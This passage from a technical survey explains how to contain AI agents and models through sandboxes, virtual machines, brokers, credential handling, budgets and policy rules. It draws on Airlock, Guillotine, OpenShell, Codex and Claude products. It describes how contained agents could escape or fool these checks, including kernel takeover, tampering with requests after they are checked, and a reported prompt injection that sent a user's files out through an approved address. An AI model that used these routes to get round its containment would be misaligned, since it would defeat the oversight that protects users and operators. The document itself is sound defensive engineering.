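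A virtual machine gives the component its own complete kernel. The hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart from the host, uses support in the processor to confine this guest kernel to its own memory. A component that took control of the guest kernel would still be inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor also imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, a hypervisor from AWS, keeps the shared part small by imitating only a few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. According to *SideKernel*, AWS uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate services, and the sandbox providers E2B and Vercel use it for agents.

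Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared how much of the host these boundaries interact with. They ran the same Python job in five products on one server and counted the kinds of system call that the boundary software made to the host's kernel. Two small virtual machines, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker, used 8 and 13 kinds, and a third used 25. gVisor used 41 and an ordinary container used 62. Firecracker's own filter allows at most 55 kinds, and gVisor's allows at most 84. The container product had no filter by default.

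The two virtual-machine products also differed from each other. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 kernel features and devices associated with past attacks. gVisor left 5 within reach, the Firecracker product 7 and the container 11. The product built on Cloud Hypervisor left 12, partly because it exposed the host's virtualization device to programs inside. A feature within reach isn't necessarily exploitable, and in a virtual machine much depends on the guest's kernel. Still, a designer who picks a virtual machine and accepts a vendor's defaults may get less protection than expected. Versions also matter. When the researchers checked, E2B's default for self-hosting customers used a Firecracker build that nobody had updated for 399 days.

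Virtual machines also work poorly in clouds where customers run them inside rented virtual machines, because the outer hypervisor has to step in whenever an inner machine needs a hypervisor to act. Wu and colleagues cite measurements in which this nesting more than doubled start-up time and cut the throughput of disk- and network-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. Virtual machines can use more memory too, because hosts usually give it to them in 2-megabyte pages for speed, while agents need it in short bursts. On software-repair tasks, the large pages took up an average of 23.3% more memory than small ones.

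ParaCell avoids hardware virtualization, and its guest kernel notifies the host whenever it takes or frees memory. Its designers estimate that nested agent tasks would finish 24.8% sooner than in a conventional small virtual machine with small pages. Large pages nearly close that gap but bring back the memory waste. Without nesting, ParaCell is 3.7% slower.

### Protecting a component from its own host

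An ordinary hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines it runs. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware hide the machine's memory and working state from the host, including the hypervisor. The host still decides when the machine runs and how much memory it gets. The machine can also prove which software it started with by showing a measurement signed by the hardware, which is called attestation. AMD, Intel and Arm each have a version of this technology.

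Confidential computing, which hides a program from its host, is useful for containment when the hidden program is the supervisor, since hiding an AI from its host does nothing to contain the AI. Confidential computing also slows programs down. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a test job took 0.34 to 2.47 seconds in an established system of confidential containers, depending on the job's size, compared with 0.15 to 1.11 seconds in Docker.

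Even separate virtual machines usually take turns on the same processor cores. A core's caches, and the circuits that predict which instruction comes next, can then hold traces of both machines' work, which may let one machine learn something about the other. Giving each machine its own cores removes that overlap. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) bases its design for containing dangerous models on this idea.

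The figures below come from different machines and programs, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Boundary | Start-up | Cost while running | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock with seccomp | About 5 ms (Wang and Zheng) | Under 0.5 µs for a simple call checked in the kernel (*SysComb*) | The kernel, apart from the files and calls that the rules block |
| Container | About 260 ms with Docker, from Wang and Zheng's ratio | Close to none | The kernel, with separate views of files, network and processes |
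| Seatbelt | Low, according to Anthropic | No figure | The kernel, apart from what the policy blocks |
| Separate Windows accounts | One setup step with administrator rights | Changing folder permissions can be slow (Wiesen) | The kernel, and any file the new account can read |
| WebAssembly | 17 ms (*WebAssembly and Unikernels*) | Slower computing than Firecracker in the same test | The runtime, and the functions the host hands over |
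| gVisor | Roughly 200 ms, an estimate by Wang and Zheng | 2–5 ms per new connection, 20–40% on sequential reads (*Caging the Agents*) | At most 84 kinds of system call |
| Firecracker | 94 ms, or 30 ms if configured beforehand (*WebAssembly and Unikernels*) | Low on its own hardware, high when nested | At most 55 kinds of system call, and the processor |
| Confidential virtual machine | No figure | About 2.2 times Docker's running time in one test (*Shielded but Lightweight*) | The processor, its firmware and the host's scheduling |
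| Dedicated cores | Not built | Unknown | A memory area for requests |

Start-up can take up most of the time of a very short job. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that starting the container took around 65% of the total time for several small cloud functions. But for code that an agent writes, much of the wait has little to do with the boundary.

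In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages and had nothing stored on the machine beforehand. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages and 2.1 to start the container and load them. Restoring a saved copy of a sandbox's memory, with a package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But it is hard to know what to save, because in 30.8% of the agent sessions they studied, the agent asked for new packages after its first step. Their system keeps a small set of saved copies and starts each job from the one that fits best, which made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods with the same storage.

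A designer who prepares the packages in advance can therefore use a stronger boundary. Firecracker's extra tenth of a second is small compared with a model call that takes a second or more, although it adds up for an agent that runs hundreds of short commands.

### What Claude and Codex use

Three products from Anthropic have three different boundaries, mainly because they need different things from the user's computer.

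When Claude writes and runs code inside the chat service claude.ai, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container is mainly meant to protect those servers, and to protect customers from one another. The isolation can be strict because the code never needs the user's own files, but Claude has no lasting workspace there, since the container's files last only for the session.

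Claude Code is useful only if it can work with a programmer's files and tools. It uses the native sandboxes, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command in its own namespaces. The agent can read files and write inside the project folder, but has no network connection by default. Adding this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. A process outside the sandbox still decides whether to apply it for each command, so a careless approval can let a command run without it.

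Codex works similarly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that it combined Landlock with seccomp on Linux and used Seatbelt on macOS. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, so the sandbox does much more to stop it from changing the user's files than from reading them. Blocking network access keeps the files' contents on the machine.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran in a full virtual machine, using Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors. The machine had its own Linux kernel and could access only the folders the user had chosen, and the user's credentials stayed outside. The harness also ran inside, so no program outside the machine could grant an exception.

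When the harness ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start, and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the harness outside and left code execution inside. It judges the loss of security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and connections available to that code. That is reasonable for the code, but the harness is now part of the trusted computing base. The harness handles text from a model that may be under an attacker's influence, and the virtual machine would no longer confine the effects of a bug in that handling.

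Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. It treats them like any other software that a user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't restrict them. The virtual machine had another drawback for companies, because their security software could no longer monitor what happened inside it.

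In Anthropic's experience, established boundaries have been more dependable than new ones. gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have worked reliably, while the part that failed was a network proxy the company wrote itself.

The literature assistant's components don't all need the same boundary. The code runner executes new code every week, some of it shaped by what the planning model has read, so it should run in gVisor or a small virtual machine with the statistics packages already loaded. The mail sender is a short, fixed program that someone can review, so a process with its own account and a few Landlock and seccomp rules is probably enough. The same setup is probably enough for the memory store.

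### Where the supervisor runs

Moving Cowork's harness raised the question of where to run the supervisor, the program that enforces the limits. Every operating layer has to settle this question. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), written after reports that agents had escaped from containers and virtual machines, compares three placements of the supervisor.

| Supervisor's place | What separates it from the agent | What would expose it |
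|---|---|---|
| On the host, outside the agent's sandbox | The host's kernel or hypervisor | Control of the host |
| In the same confidential virtual machine as the agent | The kernel inside that machine | Control of that kernel |
| In a second confidential virtual machine | The processor and its firmware | A fault in the hardware, the firmware or the supervisor's own software |

Most current products use the first placement. The second protects the agent and the supervisor from a hostile host, but leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent. Airlock uses the third and assumes that the agent may control its entire virtual machine and may be cooperating with the host.

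It builds on OpenShell, software from Nvidia that already separates an agent from its supervisor, and on Arm's version of confidential virtual machines. The two machines work together as follows:

1. The firmware checks that each machine's policy names the other as its partner, and that both started with the expected software.
2. It gives the two machines a block of memory that only they can use, and removes any memory that the agent's machine shared with the host. Nobody can change these policies afterwards.
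3. The agent's machine gets one device for network connections and one for files. Programs use them in the normal way, but software in the supervisor's machine answers every request.
4. To make a request, the agent's machine writes it into the shared memory and has the firmware alert the other side. This signal and its reply take 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 by way of the host.
5. The supervisor checks the request against the user's policy. If the policy allows it, the supervisor carries it out with its own network card and disk, adding any real password that the request needs.

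The trusted computing base is still large. It includes the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, which runs a full Linux kernel. Airlock therefore fails Anderson's test of size, just as an ordinary Linux sandbox does. But Airlock gives the agent less access to that kernel. The agent can't make system calls to it and can only send file and network requests, which the supervisor's software treats as untrusted.

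No processor with Arm's technology was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues did their work, so they measured a prototype on a development board that imitates the technology in software. They compared Airlock with the same software running in a single machine.

| Measurement | Single machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip of a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
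| Socket throughput (data sent between agent and supervisor) | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Reading and writing files, without forcing each write to disk | Baseline | At most 14% overhead |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | Baseline | 35% lower throughput |
| Average time for an agent's task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

The large drop in throughput had little effect on real tasks. The researchers ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. The average task took 7% longer. Waiting for the model made up more than 70% of the time in both setups. The work on the local machine took 33% longer, so an agent that moved large amounts of data would slow down more.

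The 7% is a rough figure, since the agents took different numbers of steps from run to run, and nobody checked whether their answers were right. It also includes the resources the supervisor takes up. The single machine had three virtual processors, while under Airlock the agent had two and the supervisor one. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real Arm hardware. To move the design to Intel or AMD processors, they would need those companies' cooperation.

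### Why graphics processors complicate isolation

In Airlock's tests, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the agent's virtual machine held only the harness and the tools. Codex is similar. Its model runs in the cloud, and its sandbox surrounds the commands that run on the user's computer. This is enough for many designers, because a model can affect their systems only through its harness. A company that runs its own models and wants to contain one has to isolate the machines that compute the model's answers. Most of that computing happens on graphics processors (GPUs).

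A GPU has its own memory, outside the limits a kernel places on ordinary programs. Mickens and colleagues explain that this memory holds a running model's intermediate results and a cache of the text it has already processed. Separating two models on the main processor therefore achieves little if they share a GPU that doesn't also separate them.

GPUs are also hard to isolate without losing speed, because programs usually run fastest when they control the GPU directly. Some devices can give a virtual machine direct control of part of their hardware, but the hypervisor then can't inspect individual requests. If it checks every request instead, each one takes longer, and a model service makes a great many. Confidential virtual machines protect main memory, so the GPU needs its own protection, and the virtual machine has to verify the device before sending it anything secret.

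### Guillotine's separate processors

Guillotine checks every request, despite the overhead. Mickens and colleagues designed it for a model that might actively look for a way out, including by studying its surroundings. They haven't built it, and it would need new processor chips.

The design has two kinds of processor core. Model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the supervising software. Each kind has its own memory and caches. No wiring connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory while it is halted, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can also lock the model core's memory settings so that the model can't add or change program code, which is meant to prevent a model from rewriting itself.

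The model cores can't access a GPU, a disk or a network card directly. To use one, the model writes a request into a memory area that both sides share and sends a signal to a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core checks the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared area. A limit on signals stops the model from overwhelming the hypervisor. Each channel to a device is a capability in the technical sense, an unforgeable token that grants use of that device. The hypervisor controls which capabilities a model gets.

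The separation makes the supervising software simpler. An ordinary hypervisor has to share processors among its guests, translate their memory addresses and intercept their privileged instructions. Guillotine's does none of this, because the wiring already keeps the two sides apart. Mickens and colleagues want it to be small enough to prove correct mathematically, and they point to seL4, a small kernel with such a proof. Of the designs in this section, Guillotine comes closest to meeting all three of Anderson's criteria. The model cannot reach the hypervisor, every request to a device passes through it, and it might be small enough to verify.

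Guillotine's hypervisor identifies itself to every computer it contacts, to warn that the connection involves a potentially dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that contained models can't work together. Human administrators can tighten the isolation in stages, up to physically destroying the machines.

The main doubt concerns the GPUs. Mickens and colleagues describe in detail how a hypervisor core inspects the model cores' memory, but they give less detail about inspecting the memory of the GPUs, which do most of a large model's computation. They also don't estimate how much a model would slow down if every instruction to a GPU had to pass through another processor. They expect Guillotine to raise the cost of running a model, and propose that the law require it for the riskiest models and reduce the liability of companies that use it.

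A less drastic form of the idea may arrive sooner. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's supervisor onto a data processing unit, a network card with its own processors, where it would check file and network requests on separate hardware. Nvidia is promoting a design of this kind, called Sentry, for its BlueField-4 cards.

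## Passing every resource request through a mediating service

A component with no network card, disk or password of its own can do useful work only through a broker, a service outside its sandbox that acts for it. The broker receives the component's request, has it checked against the policy (the rules on what to allow), and carries it out if it is allowed. Airlock's supervisor and Guillotine's hypervisor are both brokers.

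A broker acts on the component's behalf, whereas a kernel rule such as Landlock's lets the component perform the permitted action itself. The broker can therefore also add a password to a request, remove data from the reply, or count the component's requests.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the literature assistant's page-reading model needs the full text of a new paper from a publisher's site that requires the library login. A careful broker would handle this request in seven steps. OpenShell, the agent software that Airlock builds on, carries out most of them, according to Abdollahi and colleagues.

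1. A download program in the page reader's sandbox asks the kernel for a network connection. A seccomp filter stops the system call, and a small process in the sandbox forwards the request to the supervisor outside. (OpenShell calls this small process its broker, but the supervisor does the actual brokering.)
2. The supervisor establishes which component is asking. Each agent has its own supervisor, and the forwarding process identifies itself with a certificate, so the supervisor doesn't rely on a name written in the request.
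3. The broker puts the target into one standard form. Two web addresses can differ in their capital letters and still lead to the same site, so a rule that compared the raw text could miss a match.
4. The supervisor compares the request with the network policy. It checks the destination and the HTTP method, which is the part of a web request that distinguishes fetching a page from sending data.
5. If the policy allows the download, the supervisor opens the connection from its own side. The download program has only a fake login, which the supervisor replaces with the real one. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the supervisor has to decrypt the request to do this and encrypt it again for the site.
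6. The broker inspects the reply, for instance for text that looks like instructions to the model.
7. The paper goes back to the page-reading model through the same channel.

The kernel applies the filter in the first step, and a process can't remove it afterward. OpenShell also has an outer barrier that blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor, so a request that the filter missed could still only reach the supervisor. The supervisor treats everything it receives from the sandbox as untrusted, so an agent in control of the forwarding process still couldn't contact an unlisted site.

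The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that runs inside each sandbox and starts the agent as a restricted child process. Abdollahi and colleagues adapted a later version of OpenShell that runs the supervisor and the sandbox in separate containers or similar environments, so an agent that takes over its own sandbox doesn't also gain control of the supervisor.

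OpenShell's supervisor relays the bytes of the reply. Inspecting them is an extra step, which Anthropic considers worth the delay. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, proxies can use a small, fast classifier to check what a tool returns before the model reads it. Anthropic admits that this defence isn't perfect, but checking afterwards is worse, because once a hostile page has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

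Identifying the requester is harder for files. In Airlock, each file request from the agent's virtual machine includes a user number supplied by that machine's kernel. The agent may control the kernel, so the number may be false. Airlock refuses requests from any user not listed in its rules. It also loads a set of basic rules before the machine starts, and the user's own policy can only narrow them. Still, an agent in control of the kernel could use another user's number, so the firm limit is the combined permissions of all the users on that machine. If the code runner and the memory store need different rights to files, they should run in separate virtual machines.

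### Guillotine's ports

Guillotine's model cores can use devices only through the hypervisor, so it doesn't need to intercept anything. Each device has a channel called a port, which corresponds to an address in memory that the model cores share with the hypervisor. To fetch the paper, the model would put the details of its request at an agreed place in that memory and then write to the address of the network card's port. That write alerts a hypervisor core, which handles the request.

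In the design by Mickens and colleagues, all the data passes through the hypervisor in readable form, so the system can support filters in both directions. One might remove suspicious instructions from the model's input, and another might remove dangerous content from its output. The hypervisor can also close every port while leaving the model's cores switched on, which lets staff examine the memory of a model they have cut off.

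OpenShell can run existing agents unchanged because its filter catches the ordinary system calls their programs make. Software for Guillotine's model cores has to use ports, so developers would have to rewrite the part of a model's software that handles devices. In return, Guillotine's mediation would depend on wiring rather than on a filter in a large kernel.

### Access lists and capabilities

A broker can decide which requests to allow by using an access list or capabilities. An access list records which components may use a resource, and the broker checks it much as Saltzer and Schroeder's guard at the door might compare each visitor with a list of names. With capabilities, each component holds an unforgeable token for every resource it may use, like a ticket that the guard accepts from anyone who has it. OpenShell's network policy is a list of permitted destinations, while a Guillotine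 port is a capability.

Access lists make it easy to see who can use the library login and to remove someone. With capabilities, it is easy to see what one component can use and to give a sub-agent a narrower version of its parent's rights, but capabilities are harder to withdraw if components can pass copies to one another. Guillotine largely avoids this problem because its hypervisor controls the ports and can close one without finding every copy of a token.

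Capabilities also help with the confused deputy problem. Suppose the assistant's mail sender attached a file only when the request included a capability to read it. A hostile page could get the words "attach the data tables" into a summary, but the mail sender would not attach them, because the page-reading model has no capability for the tables. The attacker would have to mislead the code runner, which has one. Capabilities therefore reduce the number of components worth misleading, but they don't make any of them harder to mislead.

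Real systems often combine lists and capabilities. When a program in Airlock opens a file, the policy engine checks its list of paths and stores the resulting rights for as long as the file is open. The open file then works like a capability. The engine doesn't have to decide the rights again at every read, but a stricter rule may have no effect on files that are already open. OpenShell also fixes some limits when the sandbox is created, according to NVIDIA. An administrator can change network rules and credentials while the agent runs, but must recreate the sandbox to change the limits on files and processes.

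### Keeping credentials with the broker

Many programs get their passwords from environment variables, which are settings a process receives when it starts. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that process sandboxes in containers don't hide these variables. An agent that can run shell commands can read them in any sandbox mode.

One solution is to remove the secrets before the agent starts work. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while setup commands install software, then deletes them before the agent's phase begins. This suits a password used only during installation.

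The setup phase then needs its own protection. GitLab, whose platform stores and tests code and runs agents, warns that its setup scripts run outside the sandbox, with the access tokens of whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit a project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs with a colleague's tokens. A designer should treat that file as part of the trusted computing base and have someone review every change to it.

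The library login is different because the assistant needs it for every download. OpenShell handles this by giving the assistant a fake login and keeping the real one outside the sandbox. Even if the assistant found a network route around the supervisor, it would not have the real login.

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. Its virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's login, so a stolen copy would be much less useful to a thief than a password.

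A broker that keeps a credential prevents its theft but not every misuse. The page-reading model can't copy the library login, but it could still use it to download thousands of papers, all from approved sites. Abdollahi and colleagues also note that a site may accidentally include a credential in its reply. They suggest public-key credentials, which let the supervisor prove that it has a secret without sending it.

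### Intercepting system calls and tool calls

The page reader's download appears in a different form at each level where a broker could intercept it.

| Level | What a check can learn about the download | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| System call | The process, the network address and the port number | Which paper the program wants, or whether it is fetching or sending |
| Web request, at a proxy | The site, the page, the HTTP method and the contents | Local files, and the purpose of the download |
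| Tool call, in the harness | The tool's name and the values it receives, such as a paper's title | Anything a program does without calling a tool |

System-call checks cover programs that nobody anticipated. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's controls stay in place when an agent runs code it has just generated or starts further programs. A tool-call check is much weaker against such code, because when the code runner calls a tool that executes a script, the harness can examine the script but not the individual requests the script makes as it runs.

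However, system-call checks miss tools that run on someone else's computer. For example, Codex by default blocks network access for the commands it runs locally, but its web search has a separate setting and normally takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains. A firewall rule for local commands doesn't affect these results, which OpenAI advises users to treat as untrusted.

Tool-call checks also rely on accurate descriptions of the tools. Codex always asks for approval before using a connected tool whose description marks it as destructive. If the tool's developer left out that label, this rule wouldn't apply.

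The assistant's mail sender needs both kinds of check. A tool-call rule can compare the twelve addresses with the group's list, while a system-call rule limits the component to contacting one mail server.

### Acting on exactly what the check approved

A check protects a file only if the broker then opens the same file it checked. Symbolic links make this harder because they point to other files or folders, so a path that appears to be inside the code runner's scratch folder can lead somewhere else. Anthropic's rule is to resolve every link to its real target before checking the path. Airlock's file service does not follow links out of the folder it makes available to the agent.

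Codex applies the same principle to the folder that holds a project's version history. In some projects, a pointer to another location replaces this folder. Codex then makes both the pointer and the real folder read-only, since protecting the pointer alone would leave the history open to changes.

The request must also stay the same between being checked and being carried out. Guillotine and Airlock put requests in shared memory, where the component can still change them after sending them. A safe broker copies the request into its own memory, then checks and acts on that copy. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that an agent may tamper with anything in the shared area.

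Site names are harder to check reliably, because a computer has to look up the network address behind a name and two lookups can give different answers. Codex looks up a site before allowing a connection, and it blocks the site if the lookup fails, takes too long or gives a private address. OpenAI says this reduces the risk without removing it, because full protection would require fixing the connection to the address that passed the check. It recommends an additional control lower in the network for anyone who expects attackers to manipulate lookups.

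### Budgets

A component can do damage by making enough requests, even if each one is permitted. Brokers therefore need to limit the number of requests as well as the kinds they allow.

A common way to limit the rate of requests is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* new ones per second until it is full. Each request uses up one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. (These tokens are only a count, unlike the access tokens that serve as credentials.)

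At the start of any period the bucket contains at most *b* tokens. During a period of *T* seconds it gains at most *rT* more. The number of requests N that the broker lets through therefore satisfies

N ≤ b + rT

With *b* = 10 and *r* = 2 per second, the page-reading model can make at most 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 requests in any 60-second period. It can make ten at once, which suits a page with several parts, and then average two a second. A simpler counter that allowed 130 requests and reset at the start of each minute could let 260 through within a few seconds, half just before the reset and half just after.

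A rate limit alone isn't enough. By the same formula, this bucket would allow 1,209,610 requests in a week, and the library would probably object to even a small fraction of them. The broker should also cap the total, perhaps at 200 papers a week.

Other resources need budgets in their own units. The limits below are examples of what the literature assistant might have.

| Resource | What enforces the limit | Example | Effect of reaching it |
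|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The kernel, through control groups | Half of one core for the code runner | Its programs run more slowly |
| Total running time | The supervisor | Ten minutes per job | The supervisor stops the job |
| Memory | The kernel | 2 gigabytes for the code runner | The kernel ends one or more of its processes |
| New processes | The kernel | 50 at a time | The next attempt to start one fails |
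| Money | The broker for model calls | $5 a week for the planning model | The broker refuses further calls |

Money needs the most care because the kernel doesn't track it, and the broker learns the exact price of a model call only when the call ends. The broker should therefore reserve the maximum price before each call. Suppose the planning model has $2.00 left and requests two calls at once, each costing up to $1.50. Reserving $1.50 for the first call leaves $0.50, so the second has to wait. If the first call ends up costing $0.40, the broker returns the other $1.10, and the second can go ahead with $1.60 available. If the broker only checked the balance before each call and deducted the price afterwards, it would approve both calls and could spend $3.00.

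A component's budget also has to cover any processes or sub-agents it creates. Linux puts a new process in the same control group as its parent, so starting more processes doesn't give the code runner more memory. The broker should likewise charge a sub-agent's model calls to its parent's budget. If every new sub-agent came with a fresh $5, a planning model could increase its budget by starting sub-agents.

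The broker needs protection from too many requests, so Guillotine limits the signals that a model core can send. Airlock doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will stay available, so its guarantees don't cover an agent that only slows the supervisor down.

### What an approved address allows

According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's network policy allows connections to a list of approved destinations and refuses all others. Such lists are easy to write and read, but they can allow much more than their writers intend.

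In one reported case, for example, files left Claude Cowork through an approved address. The product can't work without contacting Anthropic's own service, so that service's address was on the approved list. The service also accepts file uploads from any of its customers, and hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's files to someone else's account. Every part of the sandbox worked as intended, and the proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

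Anthropic treats approving an address as granting access to every function there. It also added a proxy that passes a request to the service only if the request includes the token issued to the virtual machine for its session. The proxy now checks whose account the request will use as well as its destination.

The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because that is where the origin of a request is known. To Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer. But a check inside the machine depends on the machine's kernel, so an agent in full control of that kernel might be able to remove the check. It couldn't remove one on the host.

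An approved address can still let data out if it belongs to a shared service. GitLab offers its agents an optional list of more than 100 recommended addresses for downloading software and tools. The list includes Amazon's and Google's cloud storage, where anyone can open an account. GitLab leaves the list off by default, and its *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that data could leave through these addresses. It adds that an agent that takes over an approved service also gains that service's connections.

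For the literature assistant, a useful rule for the publisher's site would name the site, permit only downloads and require the library's account. The mail sender's rule should name both the mail server and the group's account, because many other people may have accounts on the same server.

### When the check can't run

A sandbox can fail to start, and a policy service can stop responding. A system fails closed if it refuses requests it can't check, and fails open if it lets them through.

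GitLab's agent sandbox originally failed open. The sandbox uses software from Anthropic to restrict an automated job to approved addresses and a few writable folders. The job's container image must include this software, and the job needs permission to create namespaces. If either was missing, the job logged a warning and ran without the sandbox. The administrators' network rules then no longer applied, so the job could contact any address its machine could reach.

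The sandbox became generally available in GitLab 18.8, and version 19.6 added an optional setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox can't start. Administrators and the owners of top-level groups can turn this setting on, and individual projects can't override it. If an organisation leaves the setting off, jobs still run unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start.

GitLab documents a gap that remains even with the setting on. The setting checks for the sandbox command inside the job, but a project that supplies its own container image or setup script decides what that command does. The check isn't tamper-proof by Anderson's first criterion, because the job controls part of it. GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine to limit jobs without a sandbox, and a firewall would help here too.

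GitLab's jobs produced a warning, but NVIDIA reports that some agent sandboxes fall back to running unprotected in containers without any message. An operator therefore has to verify the host's settings before relying on the sandbox.

A mediating service can block access when it fails but still allow requests that no rule covers. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error, but the agent may always use a tool that has no rule. This default goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny whatever nobody has explicitly permitted.

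If OpenShell's supervisor can't fetch new settings, it keeps using the last ones that worked. The agent stays restricted and can keep working, but a permission an administrator has just withdrawn may last until the connection returns. Guillotine is stricter. If its hypervisor fails an internal check, it restarts in offline isolation.

Failing closed interrupts work, but that matters less if the work can resume. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's kit for building agents stores an agent's progress outside the sandbox and can resume the agent from its last checkpoint in a new container. With that arrangement, the literature assistant could stop whenever its broker was unavailable, and the worst result would usually be a late digest.

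## Writing the rules that decide each request

A broker enforces its policy, even a bad one. Somebody has to write that policy before knowing exactly what a component will request. The simplest rules name files and websites, while others depend on the user's task or on what the component did earlier.

### A permission profile for Codex

OpenAI's Codex takes its limits from a permission profile, a named list of the files its commands can read or change and the sites they can contact. Suppose a member of the research group uses Codex to write statistics programs for the literature assistant. In the format that OpenAI's *Permissions* describes, the profile could have these entries:

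| Entry | Effect on the commands Codex runs |
|---|---|
| `":minimal" = "read"` | They can read the system folders that common tools need. |
| `"." = "write"` | They can read and change the project folder, except where a narrower entry differs. |
| `"tables" = "read"` | They can read the data tables but not change them. |
| `"**/*.env" = "deny"` | They can't open files ending in .env, which often hold passwords. |
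| `enabled = true` | They can use the network. |
| `"pypi.org" = "allow"` | They can contact this index of Python packages. |
| `"*.pythonhosted.org" = "allow"` | They can download from any address that ends this way. |
| `"test-files.pythonhosted.org" = "deny"` | They can't contact this address, although the entry above would cover it. |

For files in a Codex profile, the more specific entry wins, so a profile can block the Documents folder and still open one folder inside it. Anyone who blocks a folder therefore has to check for narrower entries that reopen part of it. If two entries name the same path, "deny" overrides "write" and "write" overrides "read". For sites, "deny" always wins, even over a more specific entry. If a profile enables the network but lists no sites, Codex gives commands full network access by default, so OpenAI advises most users to list sites as well.

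If the operating system can't enforce a profile, Codex refuses to run the command. But the profile covers only commands on the user's machine. Connected apps, tool servers, browser control and actions the user has approved to run outside the sandbox follow separate rules.

### What an administrator can lock

A company can set defaults for Codex, which its staff can change during a session, or requirements, which they can't override. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, requirements can fix:

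- which sandbox modes users can choose
- when Codex has to ask for approval, and whether a person or a model answers
- whether web searches use live pages or a stored index
- which tool servers Codex can connect to
- which files Codex must not read
- which commands Codex must not run, or must ask about first

In Codex, an administrator's rule about a command can forbid it or require approval, but can't grant permission. The strictest matching rule applies, so adding a rule can never loosen the policy. Administrators can also list the permission profiles that users may select. Codex then refuses all other profiles, including any that OpenAI adds in a later version.

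These locks have gaps. On Windows, the list of unreadable files applies to Codex's own file tools, but not to the programs that its shell commands start. If Codex can't download the requirements that a company distributes through OpenAI's service, and has no valid stored copy, it continues without them. A company can avoid depending on the download by also installing a requirements file on each machine.

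OpenAI (2026) has published settings it uses for its own staff. They permit only the read-only mode and the mode that limits writing to chosen folders. Web searches use stored pages. Commands can contact a short list of sites but not the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and they need approval for unfamiliar addresses. Some harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, run outside the sandbox without approval.

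### Broad reading rights and working tools

Codex's built-in workspace profile lets commands write only in the project and temporary folders, but read almost anything the user can read. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings all over a computer, so restricting reads to the project would break many ordinary jobs. This means commands may still be able to read a settings file elsewhere on the machine, perhaps one containing a password for an online service. To compensate, the profile turns the network off, which also prevents legitimate downloads.

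NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks the controls in a similar order. It treats three as mandatory: limits on network access, on writing outside the project, and on changing configuration files anywhere. It recommends blocking reads outside the project but doesn't require it.

Broad read access and open network access are each tolerable alone, but a designer who adds sites to a profile should also reduce its read access. The profile in the table does this by allowing reads only from the minimal system folders. Some tools will probably fail at first, and the user can add the folders those tools need. Even a strict profile leaves some risk, because programs outside the sandbox may later run files that a sandboxed command has changed. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training for such cases.

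### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A permission profile allows or denies each request without regard to earlier ones. The literature assistant is allowed to read a private table and to send mail to an outside subscriber, but the group might not want it to send that mail after reading the table. Enforcing that rule requires a record of what the assistant has already done.

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, introduced security automata to express such rules. A security automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and arrows labeled with actions. The monitor checks each action before it happens. If the current state has an arrow for that action, the automaton follows the arrow and the program continues. If there is no arrow, the monitor stops the program. The rule "no mail to outsiders after reading a private file" needs two states:

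```
start
  |
  v
( CLEAN ) ------ read a private file ------> ( EXPOSED )
 |     ^                                      |     ^
 +-----+                                      +-----+
 any other action,                            any action except
 including mail to outsiders                  mail to an outsider
```

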